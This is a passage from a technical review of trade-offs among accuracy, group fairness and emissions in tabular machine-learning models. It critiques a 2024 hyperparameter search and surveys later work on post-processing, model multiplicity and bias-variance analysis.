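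The most attractive compromise is on Support2, where the decision tree is 2.1 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate model but narrows the gap from 2.6 points to 0.5 and has 77% lower emissions. On Loan Default, equal weighting lowers accuracy by 15 points to narrow a gap of only 1.3 points. Few lenders would want that trade-off, and it shows how much the result depends on the rescaling.

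The paper reports that emissions and fairness conflict more strongly than emissions and accuracy on all five datasets. Its results contradict this on LSAC and Loan Default, where a single model has both the lowest emissions and the lowest disparity. On Adult, emissions and fairness do conflict, but the emissions saving is small. The lowest-emission tree emits 0.8 milligrams less than the compromise model, which corresponds to about 8 joules, and has a disparity of 0.446.

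### The least disparate models look like constant predictors

Base rates from other work suggest that the lowest-disparity model on each dataset, not only Adult, does about as well as a constant predictor.

*Reranking individuals*, a 2024 study of fair classification, reports that 23.93% of the people in Adult have a high income, so answering "no" for everyone would be right 76.1% of the time. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) also gives 76% for a constant predictor. In COMPAS, 3,963 of 7,214 defendants (54.9%) did not reoffend, according to *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms on the Sustainability* (De Martino, Voria and colleagues, 2025). In the bar passage study behind LSAC, 21,886 of 23,086 participants (94.8%) eventually passed.

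The Loan Default figure comes from a weaker source, the description of Hugging Face's *loan default risk predictor*. That model was trained on what seems to be the same public data, in which 75.7% of borrowers repaid. For Support2, *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 2,328 deaths in hospital among 8,873 patients, or 26.2%.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the lowest-disparity model | Accuracy of a constant predictor | Constant answer |
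|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.767 | 0.761 | Low income |
| COMPAS | 0.460 | 0.451 | Will reoffend |
| LSAC | 0.946 | 0.948 | Will pass |
| Loan Default | 0.745 | 0.757 | Will repay |
| Support2 | 0.255 | 0.262 | Will die in hospital |

The share of positive cases in a random test set varies by chance, typically by about one percentage point on COMPAS and Support2 and by less than half a point on the larger datasets. The figures for COMPAS, LSAC and Support2 match what constant predictors would produce. The Adult model is 0.6 points above a constant predictor, so it may identify a few high earners correctly. The Loan Default model is 1.2 points below, which is more than chance would usually explain. But the paper used 139,202 records and the Hugging Face figure is based on 146,829, so the share of defaulters may differ.

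On COMPAS and Support2, the model seems to give everyone the less common answer. No developer would need to accept this, because reversing every prediction of a yes-or-no model turns an accuracy of a into 1 − a and leaves the demographic parity gap unchanged:

|(1 − p₀) − (1 − p₁)| = |p₀ − p₁|

Here p₀ and p₁ are the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Reversing each model's predictions would raise the Support2 model's accuracy from 0.255 to 0.745 and the COMPAS model's from 0.460 to 0.540, without extra training. The gap would stay at zero.

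These models probably won because every constant predictor has a disparity of exactly zero, and ties don't seem to have been broken by accuracy. They weren't broken by emissions either, since on Adult the compromise model matches the lowest-disparity model on accuracy and disparity to three decimals but emitted less. XGBoost may produce constant predictors easily in this search because one of its nine settings changes the relative weight of positive and negative rows. With enough weight on the positive rows, a model will predict "positive" for everyone.

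This changes how large the trade-offs look. Pagliari and colleagues call the fall in accuracy on Adult, from 0.861 to 0.767, small. But the best model beats the constant predictor by only 10 percentage points, and the lowest-disparity model beats it by 0.6. They call the fall on Support2, from 0.977 to 0.255, significant, but the compromise tree has a gap between groups of half a percentage point at an accuracy of 0.956.

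Constant predictors may also explain a link the authors draw between privacy and fairness. They write that the lowest-disparity model always has stronger privacy protection than the other winners. On four datasets it was trained on noisier data than the most accurate model, but on Loan Default both used the original data. Noise weakens the patterns in the training data, and a model that finds no pattern tends to give everyone the same answer, so a disparity of zero may mean that the model learned very little.

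### Which gap, which outcome and which groups

The paper gives two definitions of disparity, and the Adult results indicate that it used the demographic parity gap, which fits them much better than the loss gap. In the version of Adult used in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017), 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. A model that always predicts "no" would therefore have a loss gap of 0.20 but a demographic parity gap of 0, and the reported disparity is 0.000.

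For the decision tree with a disparity of 0.446, that figure is also unlikely to be a difference in error rates between men and women. The tree's overall error rate is 0.274, and men make up about two thirds of the data. If its error rate were 0.446 higher for men, the rate for women would be below zero. If it were 0.446 higher for women, the tree would be wrong about 57% of women and 13% of men, although answering "no" for every woman would be wrong about only 11% of them. This arithmetic treats loss as the share of wrong predictions. The reported disparities are therefore probably parity gaps, which don't reveal whether a model makes more errors for women or for men.

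It is also unclear which outcome the models predicted on Support2. The paper describes it as survival over 180 days, but 0.255 fits death in hospital. The dataset's page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *SUPPORT2* (2023), suggests death in hospital as the yes-or-no task. Death at any time during the study doesn't fit, because *DeepSurv* (2016) gives its rate as 68.1%. At that rate, constant predictors would score 0.68 or 0.32.

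On LSAC, there was almost no trade-off between accuracy and group disparity when sex was the protected attribute, because women and men passed the bar exam at about the same rate. *Privilege Scores* (2025), which analyzed 22,407 of the students, found no relevant effects of gender and concentrated on race. In the original study, 77.6% of Black participants eventually passed, compared with 96.7% of white participants. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have a parity gap of 19 percentage points, and a search that measured the racial gap might have found a much steeper trade-off.

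Accuracy is also not very informative on LSAC, because nearly all students pass. The neural network's accuracy of 0.949 is only 0.001 higher than that of predicting that everyone will pass, so the extra emissions produced almost no ability to identify the students who fail.

### Two accuracies that look too high

The two highest accuracies in the study, 0.999 on Loan Default and 0.977 on Support2, are also suspicious because a model can score this well through leakage. Leakage occurs when a column in the data gives away the outcome. For example, a column that the lender fills in only after a borrower defaults would identify defaulters perfectly, but it is still empty when the lender decides whether to make the loan.

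Leakage is common in public loan data. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark assembled from such datasets, includes automatic checks for it. When US Small Business Administration loans are split by whether the term is a multiple of 12 months, one group has a default rate of 3.6% and the other 87.7%. In another dataset, a credit score is missing only for people who defaulted. Similar leakage may explain the 0.999 on Loan Default, which Pagliari and colleagues don't discuss.

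For Support2 the evidence is more direct. Pagliari's team lists "follow-up days" among the columns. If a patient dies in hospital, follow-up ends on the day the hospital stay ends, so a model that has both dates can often work out whether the patient died there. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) removed the time of death, the length of stay, hospital charges, doctors' survival estimates and several other columns before predicting death in hospital. Pagliari's team doesn't describe removing any.

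If leakage produced these accuracies, the trade-offs measured from them are wrong too. A Support2 model without the revealing columns would be less accurate, and its gap between women and men could be wider or narrower.

### Does accuracy always trade against disparity?

The paper concludes that accuracy "can always trade for Fairness" on all five datasets. It also reports the correlation between accuracy and disparity among the trials of each family. A positive correlation means that more accurate trials tended to have wider gaps, and a negative one means that they tended to have narrower gaps.

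| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.518 | 0.472 | −0.072 | 0.519 | 0.485 |
| COMPAS | 0.439 | 0.383 | 0.526 | 0.871 | 0.449 |
| Loan Default | −0.348 | −0.608 | −0.612 | −0.283 | 0.493 |
| LSAC | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.137 | −0.093 | −0.570 |
| Support2 | −0.202 | −0.321 | −0.054 | −0.188 | 0.028 |

Of the 25 correlations, 14 are positive and 11 are negative, but four of the 25 are too close to zero to show a clear relationship. COMPAS is the only dataset where all five correlations are positive. On Loan Default and Support2, only the neural networks have a positive correlation, and the one on Support2 is 0.028.

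The claim about trade-offs applies to models on the Pareto front for two measures, where improving one measure worsens the other by definition. The correlations cover all the trials in a family, including poor ones. The negative correlations are encouraging for a developer whose current model is far from the front, since better settings may improve both measures.

Even the positive correlations are hard to interpret. Constant predictors have low accuracy and no disparity, so a search that produces many of them will show a positive correlation between accuracy and disparity, however the two are related among useful models. Noise can have the same effect if it lowers both together. The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't report how many of the 2,000 trials each family received.

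The winners' scores may also be inflated by selection, since the study has no separate validation set. The UCI page for Support2 suggests a three-way split for choosing among models.

### Predicting the measures before training

To save some of the electricity that a search spends on discarded models, the authors used their completed trials to train three regressions, which predict a model's accuracy, disparity and emissions before anyone trains it. The inputs describe the dataset, the model and the noise level. The method is ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. These are the most important inputs:

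| Input | Accuracy | Disparity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, no noise | 1.118 | 0.843 | −0.153 |
| Noise level ε = 10 | 0.326 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Noise level ε = 7 | 0.402 | 0.215 | −0.018 |
| Noise level ε = 5.5 | 0.446 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Noise level ε = 3 | 0.306 | 0.326 | 0.018 |
| Model is a neural network | 0.537 | −0.200 | 1.902 |
| Number of network layers | −0.024 | 0.021 | 0.417 |
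| Size of network layers | −0.067 | −0.006 | 0.102 |
| Number of columns | 0.322 | −0.416 | 0.006 |
| Number of categorical columns | 0.069 | −0.413 | 0.071 |
| Number of distinct values in columns | −0.094 | 0.317 | −0.016 |
| Variance of the outcome | −0.461 | −0.149 | 0.034 |
| R² on test data | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

R² is the share of the variation that a regression accounts for. The measures must have been rescaled, because accuracy can't rise by 1.118 in ordinary units. Only the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients are therefore informative.

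Neural networks have by far the largest effect on emissions, and emissions rise further with more layers. Their coefficient for disparity is −0.200, which means smaller gaps than other families when the other inputs are equal. Adding layers or making them larger hardly changes the predicted disparity. These results are weak evidence against the authors' expectation that neural networks would worsen fairness by overfitting, because the regression accounts for only 38% of the variation in disparity and compares neural networks with four other families at once.

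Among the noise levels in the table, accuracy doesn't rise steadily as noise falls, and disparity follows no clear pattern. The big difference is between the original data and artificial data of any kind, with higher accuracy and wider group disparities on the original data.

The coefficient for the outcome's variance partly reflects how accurate a model can be by predicting the same outcome for everyone. For a yes-or-no outcome with base rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), or about 0.05 on LSAC and 0.25 on COMPAS. Where the variance is low, nearly everyone has the same outcome, so such a model can be highly accurate. This would give the variance a negative coefficient, as in the table.

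The authors build a filter on these predictions:

1. The developer sets a minimum accuracy, a maximum disparity and a maximum for emissions, and specifies a privacy level.
2. The program calculates the features of the dataset, such as its number of columns.
3. For each candidate model, the three regressions predict accuracy, disparity and emissions.
4. The program returns the candidates whose predictions meet all three limits, and the developer chooses among them.

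Suppose a developer requires an accuracy of at least 0.80, a gap of at most 0.05 and emissions of at most 10 milligrams. An XGBoost model with predicted values of 0.85, 0.03 and 4 milligrams meets all three requirements, but a neural network with predicted values of 0.87, 0.04 and 120 milligrams fails on emissions.

The filter is least reliable for disparity. With an R² of 0.38, the typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.38), or 0.79, times the standard deviation of disparity across trials. If that standard deviation were 0.10, the typical error would be 0.08, larger than the developer's limit of 0.05. In that case, the XGBoost model with a predicted gap of 0.03 could easily have an actual gap of 0.10.

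Predictions for a new dataset are more uncertain still, because the regressions were fitted to only five datasets, and so to just five values for the number of columns and for the outcome's variance. The paper doesn't report whether the predictions were tested on a dataset that wasn't used to fit the regressions. It concludes that fairness depends more on the data than the other measures do, which makes it harder to guarantee by choosing a family and hyperparameters. The filter could still save energy by ruling out candidates with high predicted emissions, but the developer would have to train the remaining models to learn their gaps.

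### Studies since 2024

No later search appears to have recorded accuracy, group disparity and measured energy for every trial on tabular data. Studies from 2025 and 2026 either measure all three without running a search or run a search with only two of them.

De Martino and colleagues measured all three in 3,360 training runs. They combined four model types with six methods of bias mitigation and an untreated baseline, on four datasets that include Adult and COMPAS, and repeated each combination 30 times. They measured energy more carefully than Pagliari's team describes doing. Because a processor's temperature affects its energy use, they warmed the processor up with five minutes of calculation before measuring and paused for a minute after each run. The method that narrowed gaps between groups most, exponentiated gradient reduction, also used significantly more energy than the baseline.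 But they kept hyperparameters at default values, so the results don't show what a search could achieve without bias mitigation.

*Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) introduces ECOpt, which searches for the Pareto front between energy use and predictive performance. It uses Bayesian optimization, choosing each new trial with the help of a statistical model of past results. *ExaTune* (November 2026) instead trains a model for every combination on a grid, so researchers know the best possible result on that grid. It compares five search methods on eight such grids by time, coverage, best score, energy and emissions, though energy records for Adult are not yet available. The comparison leaves out group disparity. Adding it for Adult would give the exact front for that grid, and anyone could then check how much of the front a shorter search finds.

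The 2024 study also lacks the model families that are now the most accurate for some tabular tasks. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares accuracy and disparity for neural networks trained in advance on many tables and then applied to new ones. Two of these, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, had the highest average accuracy and some of the widest gaps between groups. Older kinds of model were generally less accurate and had gaps of similar size, so choosing them would have reduced accuracy without narrowing the gaps.

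*Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy, social bias and energy together for language models. The study tested three models under seven conditions meant to make evaluation more efficient. Its energy figures cover evaluation, not training. Processing more questions at once kept accuracy within 0.35 percentage points of the baseline and saved energy in five of six cases. Storing the models' numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 largely preserved quality but used 1.8 to 4.3 times as much energy, though developers often do this to save computing resources.

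## Must a more accurate model have a wider gap between groups?

In the 2024 search by Pagliari and colleagues, accuracy and disparity between groups rose together in some model families and moved in opposite directions in others. Whether a more accurate model must have a wider gap depends partly on the mathematics of the gap measure and partly on how developers search.

### The pull of unequal base rates

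In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. A model that predicted everyone's income correctly would give positive predictions to the same percentages, so its demographic parity gap would be 0.20, the difference in base rates. Overfitting would not cause this gap, because the model would also be right about people it had never seen.

Similar arithmetic applies to imperfect models. Let p₁ and p₀ be the two groups' base rates, and suppose the model has the same true-positive rate t and the same false-positive rate f in both groups. A group's positive-prediction rate is then p × t + (1 − p) × f, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

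demographic parity gap = |p₁ − p₀| × |t − f|

As a model improves, t rises and f falls, so the gap grows towards the difference in base rates. These are invented models for Adult:

| Model | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Weak model | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Good model | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
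| Perfect predictor | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The most accurate Adult model in the 2024 search had an accuracy of 0.861 and a gap of 0.167. This gap is wider than the 0.12 in the table, probably because the model's true-positive and false-positive rates also differed between women and men.

Removing the sex column doesn't solve the problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* that models trained without it have shown similar disparities, because other columns carry some of the same information.

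Moving toward perfect accuracy can also narrow a gap. The decision tree with a gap of 0.446 in the 2024 search would have a gap of 0.20 if it were perfectly accurate. If two groups have equal base rates, a perfect predictor has no parity gap.

A model's accuracy is limited when its parity gap is smaller than the difference in base rates between groups. A group's positive-prediction rate can differ from its base rate only through errors, so the group's error rate is at least as large as that difference. If the parity gap is g and the base rates differ by 0.20, the error rates of women and men must therefore add up to at least 0.20 − g. Zhao and Gordon proved this for a gap of zero. Women make up about a third of Adult, so a model with a gap of zero loses the least overall accuracy by making all its errors on women. That loss is 0.20 ÷ 3, or about 0.07.

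A model with no parity gap could therefore still have an accuracy of 0.93. The best real models reach only about 0.86, so unequal base rates alone don't make a gap necessary at that accuracy. Their gaps depend on which people they can identify from the available columns.

### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

The argument doesn't apply to the equalized odds gap. A perfect predictor has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 in every group, so its gap is zero whatever the base rates are. A constant predictor also has a gap of zero. Between these extremes the gap can widen and then narrow, so a more accurate model may have a larger or a smaller gap.

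The three measures conflict when base rates differ. If the equalized odds gap is zero, then by the formula above the demographic parity gap is zero only when t = f, which means that the model gives positive predictions equally often to truly positive and truly negative people. As noted earlier, the loss gap is then zero only when the false-negative rate, 1 − t, equals f. Both conditions hold only at t = f = 0.5, so all three gaps can be zero only if the model is no more accurate than a coin toss.

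Developers therefore have to decide which gap matters. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) argue that this depends on the kind of decision. In their view, a program that hands out help should be judged on the people in need whom it misses, while a bail decision should be judged on the people it wrongly marks as dangerous. In *FairPilot*, Di Carlo, Nezami and colleagues (2023) write that the relationships among the measures depend on the context and are hard to know in advance. In their earlier research, some measures were strongly correlated and others were unrelated. Their tool trains a grid of models once and then draws a separate Pareto front for each measure the user selects.

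### Searches that scored accuracy and disparity

Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, ran one of the largest such searches, with about 40,000 models on four datasets. Their method, Fairband, adds a fairness score to Hyperband, the method that trains many models briefly and continues only with the best. It ranks models by

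α × predictive score + (1 − α) × fairness score

The program can set α, the weight on prediction, itself, as 0.5 + 0.5 × (average fairness score − average predictive score). The weight therefore falls if the models so far predict well but treat groups unequally. Each trial draws one of five model families and random settings. Early rounds save time by using only a small share of the training rows, about 1% in the most exploratory schedule.

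The task on the Adult dataset was to find people with *low* incomes for an assistance program. The predictive score was precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. The decision threshold was set so that each model identified half of all low earners. The fairness score measured how closely the true-positive rates of women and men matched, with 100 meaning a perfect match. Among thousands of models, one had 0.8% lower precision than the most precise model and a 44.8% higher fairness score.

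That pair is the most quoted result, but it is one striking comparison out of thousands, so selection optimism may flatter it. The models that Fairband selected automatically cost more. These are averages on test data over 15 runs, with ordinary Hyperband, which ignores disparity, as the comparison:

| Dataset | Predictive score | Hyperband: predictive score | Fairband: predictive score | Hyperband: fairness | Fairband: fairness |
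|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors Choose (school projects at risk of going unfunded) | Precision | 53.4 | 50.0 | 34.7 | 87.3 |
| Adult | Precision | 99.4 | 90.1 | 53.3 | 93.9 |
| COMPAS | Precision | 82.6 | 79.2 | 24.1 | 41.6 |
| Bank account fraud | True-positive rate | 69.0 | 62.6 | 43.9 | 74.9 |

On Adult, the models Fairband selected lost 9.3 points of precision but gained 40.6 points on the fairness score. Choosing people at random would give a precision of about 76%, the share of low earners, so the loss was about 40% of the best models' gain over random choice. Cruz and colleagues also found that fairness scores varied widely at every level of precision, including the highest.

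Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues found a wide range of gaps among logistic regressions on Adult, but the best of those regressions reached an accuracy of only 81%. Their random forests reached 85.7%, and among the forests within a point of that, the gap in true-positive rates between women and men ran from 7.5 to 23 points. Within the most accurate family, a developer can therefore cut the gap by two thirds by choosing different settings, but can't bring it close to zero. The COMPAS results are less informative because logistic regression reached 97% accuracy, against the 67% to 69% that other searches report, which suggests that a column in the data revealed the outcome.

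*Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2020) found that tuning ordinary hyperparameters under a fairness limit gave more accurate models, with smaller gaps between groups, than methods that alter the training data. The hyperparameters that control regularization, meaning penalties or limits that keep a model simple, mattered most.

Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, asked whether a developer can narrow a gap without losing any accuracy. They first trained 96 ordinary neural networks per dataset, one for each combination of six settings, and kept the most accurate on validation data. They then trained 960 networks with an added penalty on disparity, combining the same 96 settings with ten penalty strengths. From these they picked the network with the smallest disparity among those at least as accurate as the ordinary winner. In one version, a second network tries to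 guess a person's group from the prediction, and the first network incurs a penalty when the guess succeeds. That version gave these results on test data:

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | White and nonwhite | 0.688 | 0.694 | 0.145 | 0.026 |
| Adult | Women and men | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.184 | 0.149 |
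| Bank marketing | Under 35 and older | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Heritage Health (patients) | Up to 65 and older | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.397 | 0.389 |

Islam and colleagues describe two ways to narrow the gap without losing accuracy. First, the penalty works as regularization, so it can reduce overfitting and improve accuracy on new data. On COMPAS, where they found more overfitting than elsewhere, the gap almost disappeared. Second, two models can make the same number of errors on different people, so a search can pick the one that spreads its errors more evenly across groups.

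The accuracy gains are tiny. On COMPAS, they come to about nine more correct predictions in a test set of about 1,440. The penalized networks also had ten times as many trials as the ordinary ones, which may explain some of their advantage. A narrower search that kept the ordinary winner's settings and varied only the penalty found no network on Adult or Bank that matched the winner's accuracy with a smaller gap, though a search over all the settings did.

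### Post-processing the most accurate model

All these searches look for a model that already has a small gap. Post-processing instead starts from a trained model and changes only its decision thresholds. Most classifiers produce a score, such as an estimated probability of a high income, and give a positive prediction to everyone whose score is above a threshold, often 0.5. A developer can set a different threshold for each group.

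The invented example of 100 women and 100 men shows the effect. For men, the model's true-positive rate was 0.80 and its false-positive rate was 0.20. Suppose that 13 women have scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and that 6 of them are high earners. Lowering the threshold for women to 0.4 changes the results as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-earning women whom the model finds | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
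| Other women whom the model flags | 7 of 70 | 14 of 70 |
| Equalized odds gap (larger difference) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Accuracy, both groups | 0.805 | 0.800 |

Closing the equalized odds gap adds only one error among 200 people, because the 13 women had scores close to 0.5. If a person's score s is an accurate probability, changing their prediction from negative to positive changes the expected number of correct predictions by 2s − 1. This is a loss of 0.08 at a score of 0.46 and 0.80 at a score of 0.10. The first reductions in a gap therefore lose little accuracy, and later ones lose more as the thresholds reach people about whom the model is more certain. The remaining parity gap of 0.12 is the base-rate difference of 0.20 multiplied by t − f, here 0.60.

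Rodolfa and colleagues tested group thresholds on four public-policy problems:

- finding 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, at risk of a return to jail, for mental health outreach
- choosing which apartment buildings to inspect in San Jose, California
- finding 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- finding 1,000 school projects at risk of going unfunded on the platform DonorsChoose

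In each case, they trained a large grid of models and measured precision among the people or projects selected. They then set thresholds that gave every group the same true-positive rate without changing the total number selected. To imitate real use, they set the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period.

Without the adjustment, the true-positive rate was 50% higher for white people than for others in the jail problem, and the disparity reached 250% in the student problem. With the adjustment, precision changed by no more than one percentage point on any problem, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Some of the tests covered few time periods, so they could have missed a small loss. In the jail problem, every model in the grid had a significant disparity before adjustment, so choosing a different one would not have removed it. A hyperparameter search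 can fail in this way when all the candidates learn the same pattern from the same data.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared post-processing with the alternatives on a much larger scale. They trained 11,000 models, mainly on five prediction tasks from US census surveys with 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each. For each task, they combined four model families with five bias-mitigation methods, which gave 20 algorithms including the unaltered families, and trained each algorithm with 50 random hyperparameter settings. They defined the equalized odds gap as the largest difference in true-positive or false-positive rate between any two of four racial groups.

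Many mitigation methods leave some gap between groups, while developers usually post-process a model until the gap is zero. A direct comparison therefore puts post-processing at a disadvantage, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the most accurate group thresholds for any permitted gap r, such as 0.05. Because the methods also start from models of different quality, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group thresholds that gave it the highest accuracy regardless of disparity. They then took the model with the highest validation accuracy after this step and post-processed it for each value of r.

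On the test data of all five tasks, the front from this single model matched or dominated all 1,000 models, within 95% confidence intervals. Some of those models were trained without a mitigation method and with random settings, so the result is also evidence against trying to narrow gaps through hyperparameter search alone. A search was still necessary to find the accurate model. On three of the five tasks, that model came from a mitigation method, which had apparently helped by producing better scores.

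The unmitigated models formed a cluster with high accuracy and wide gaps. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 across four racial groups. When Cruz and Hardt repeated the experiment with only white and Black people, the gap was 0.16, so the apparent conflict between high accuracy and a narrow gap also depends on how many groups a study compares.

Hardt and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason. If a model's scores are nearly optimal, post-processing them gives a model close to the best possible under equalized odds. Researchers have since constructed exceptions, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data, perhaps because gradient-boosted trees already produce nearly optimal scores on tabular data. They did not test images or text.

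A gap of exactly zero requires every group to have the same pair of true-positive and false-positive rates, and the only pairs available to all groups are those that the model can reach for its worst-predicted group. Post-processing may therefore have to replace some predictions for the other groups with random ones, so the gap closes partly because predictions get worse for the people for whom the model was most accurate. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 0.05 made the random predictions unnecessary. Post-processing also requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision.

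### Many models tie on accuracy

The threshold example produced two models with almost the same accuracy and very different gaps. Researchers call this model multiplicity. The Rashomon set contains all models whose accuracy is within a small tolerance ε of the best.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, consider every possible model. They treat a model as a list of yes-or-no answers for N people, so there are 2ᴺ possible models, or about 10⁶⁰ for 200 people. They keep the models whose accuracy is within ε of that of an ideal classifier, which uses each person's true probability of a positive outcome.

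A model drawn at random from this set has a much wider gap between groups than the model with the smallest gap. Developers who optimize only for accuracy will therefore usually miss it. The set grows very quickly with the tolerance ε, so a slightly larger ε gives a search many more models to choose from. On large datasets, however, the average model in the set loses about as much accuracy as ε allows, so a company that accepts a loss of one point should expect to lose about one point.

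These results are an upper limit. The set includes many lists of answers that no learning algorithm would produce, and nobody knows the true probabilities in practice. Dai and colleagues also describe earlier theoretical work by Laufer and others showing that finding the least disparate model is computationally hard in general and that its advantage may not carry over to new data.

Multiplicity also has a drawback for individuals, because when two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, the decision depends on which one the developer happened to choose. Dai and colleagues calculate the chance that switching between such models would reverse a decision. This chance varies with how certain the prediction is.

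Two studies from December 2025 suggest that real searches find some of this variety. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which examines when a developer can stop looking, found that disparity varied a lot among its models and accuracy varied little. Picking the least disparate model would have reduced accuracy very little. The paper warns that lenders could get different results because their data has far more rows and richer credit histories than the public datasets it used. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) searched on US mortgage data, Adult and a small German credit dataset, and kept 250 to 464 models per dataset that were within 10% of the best accuracy. It argues that looking for low disparity can make a search more thorough and turn up models that are better on both measures. However, the 10% tolerance is so loose that on Adult it would admit models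 barely better than a constant predictor.

### An inherent conflict or an incomplete search

*TabTune* (2025), a study of neural networks pretrained on many tables, calls the trade-off between accuracy and disparity "fundamental". One of its models, MITRA, had a parity gap below 0.02 but an accuracy of only 0.69 to 0.73, while two others had accuracies of 0.87 to 0.88 and equalized odds gaps of 0.27 to 0.29. This is weak support, because the figures measure different kinds of gap, and a model that always predicts the same class would also have low accuracy and no parity gap.

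*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* gives better evidence. It reports on a tabular foundation model pretrained to have low disparity. In each artificial training table, one column represented the protected attribute, and the training penalized the model whenever its internal representation revealed that column. On 120 census tasks, the gaps between groups were 32% to 75% smaller than with the strongest existing tabular foundation model, and accuracy was 2% to 11% lower.

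Other researchers think the trade-off arises mostly because searches ignore disparity or methods are inefficient. Equally accurate models can have different gaps, which supports this view, as do failures of bias mitigation. When Chen, Zhang and their coauthors applied 17 mitigation methods to eight tasks, predictive performance fell significantly in 53% of cases and disparity fell significantly in 46%. In 25% of cases, both performance and disparity got worse.

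Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, call the trade-off inherent, but their experiment supports both views. They trained logistic regressions to predict employment and gradually increased a penalty on disparity. The resulting models moved away from the Pareto front of the two groups' losses, so another model would have served women or men better without serving the other group worse. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that in image models, the training algorithm and whether the network was pretrained affected both accuracy and group disparities, so comparisons that fix these settings for every method can favor the wrong method.

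The two views mostly describe different parts of the same front. If a developer starts from a model chosen for accuracy alone, better settings or group thresholds can often narrow the gap while losing a point of accuracy or less. Once a model is on the front, any further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by definition, and the loss grows as the target gap approaches zero. Better data can remove this loss for equalized odds, but not for demographic parity when base rates differ, because even a perfect predictor would then have a gap that could only be closed by making errors.

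All of these losses in accuracy are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. Islam and colleagues cite work that questions this assumption. If past discrimination distorted the records, a model that departs from them may describe people more accurately even though its measured accuracy is lower.

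## Do more complex models treat groups less equally?

The few studies that varied model size on tabular data mostly found that larger models did better for the people whom small models served worst. Developers often expect larger models to treat small groups worse. A model with more parameters can fit more chance patterns in its training data, and a small group supplies fewer examples to correct them. Pagliari and colleagues expected neural networks to worsen group disparities for this reason, but their regression linked neural networks to smaller disparities. In some image-recognition experiments, however, large networks did perform very badly on small groups.

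### Bias, variance and noise

In their 2018 paper on loss gaps, Chen and colleagues divide each group's average error into three parts. To define these parts, they imagine a developer who trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of people.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the available columns don't settle the outcome. Two people with the same age, education and job can have different incomes.
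- Bias is the error that arises because the typical prediction across all these models differs from the best possible one. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has bias however much data there is.
- Variance is the error that arises because models trained on different samples make different predictions. Overfitting increases it.

For squared error, the three parts add up:

group error = noise + bias + variance

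loss gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

A larger model usually has less bias, because it can fit more complicated patterns, and more variance, because it also fits chance patterns in the training data. Its size doesn't affect the noise. The overfitting argument therefore covers only the difference in variance between groups, which the differences in bias and noise may offset. Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, a model can have an expected loss gap of zero only if it has more bias or variance than the best possible model, or if the developer collects additional features.

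For yes-or-no predictions, variance can reduce error. Suppose the best prediction for a person is "positive", but 60% of the models predict "negative". The typical prediction is wrong, so the bias is 1. The other 40% of the models are right, so variance reduces this person's error by 0.4. Extra variance can therefore help a group that the models usually get wrong.

Chen and colleagues also write that noise cancels out when a developer compares the gaps of two models. This is true for squared error but may not be for yes-or-no predictions. Their formula for those predictions multiplies the noise by a factor that depends on how often the model makes the best prediction, so the noise terms of two models can differ.

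### How model size and group size interact

Linear regression shows the size of the effect. Suppose a developer fits a separate regression for each group, the true relationship is linear and the columns follow a normal distribution. With n people, p parameters and a noise variance of σ², the expected squared error on new people exceeds the noise by

variance part = σ² × p ÷ (n − p − 1)

This is the result for a group of 10,000 people and a group of 500, with a noise variance of 1:

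| Parameters | Variance part, group of 10,000 | Variance part, group of 500 | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.251 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.031 | 1.508 | 1.48 |

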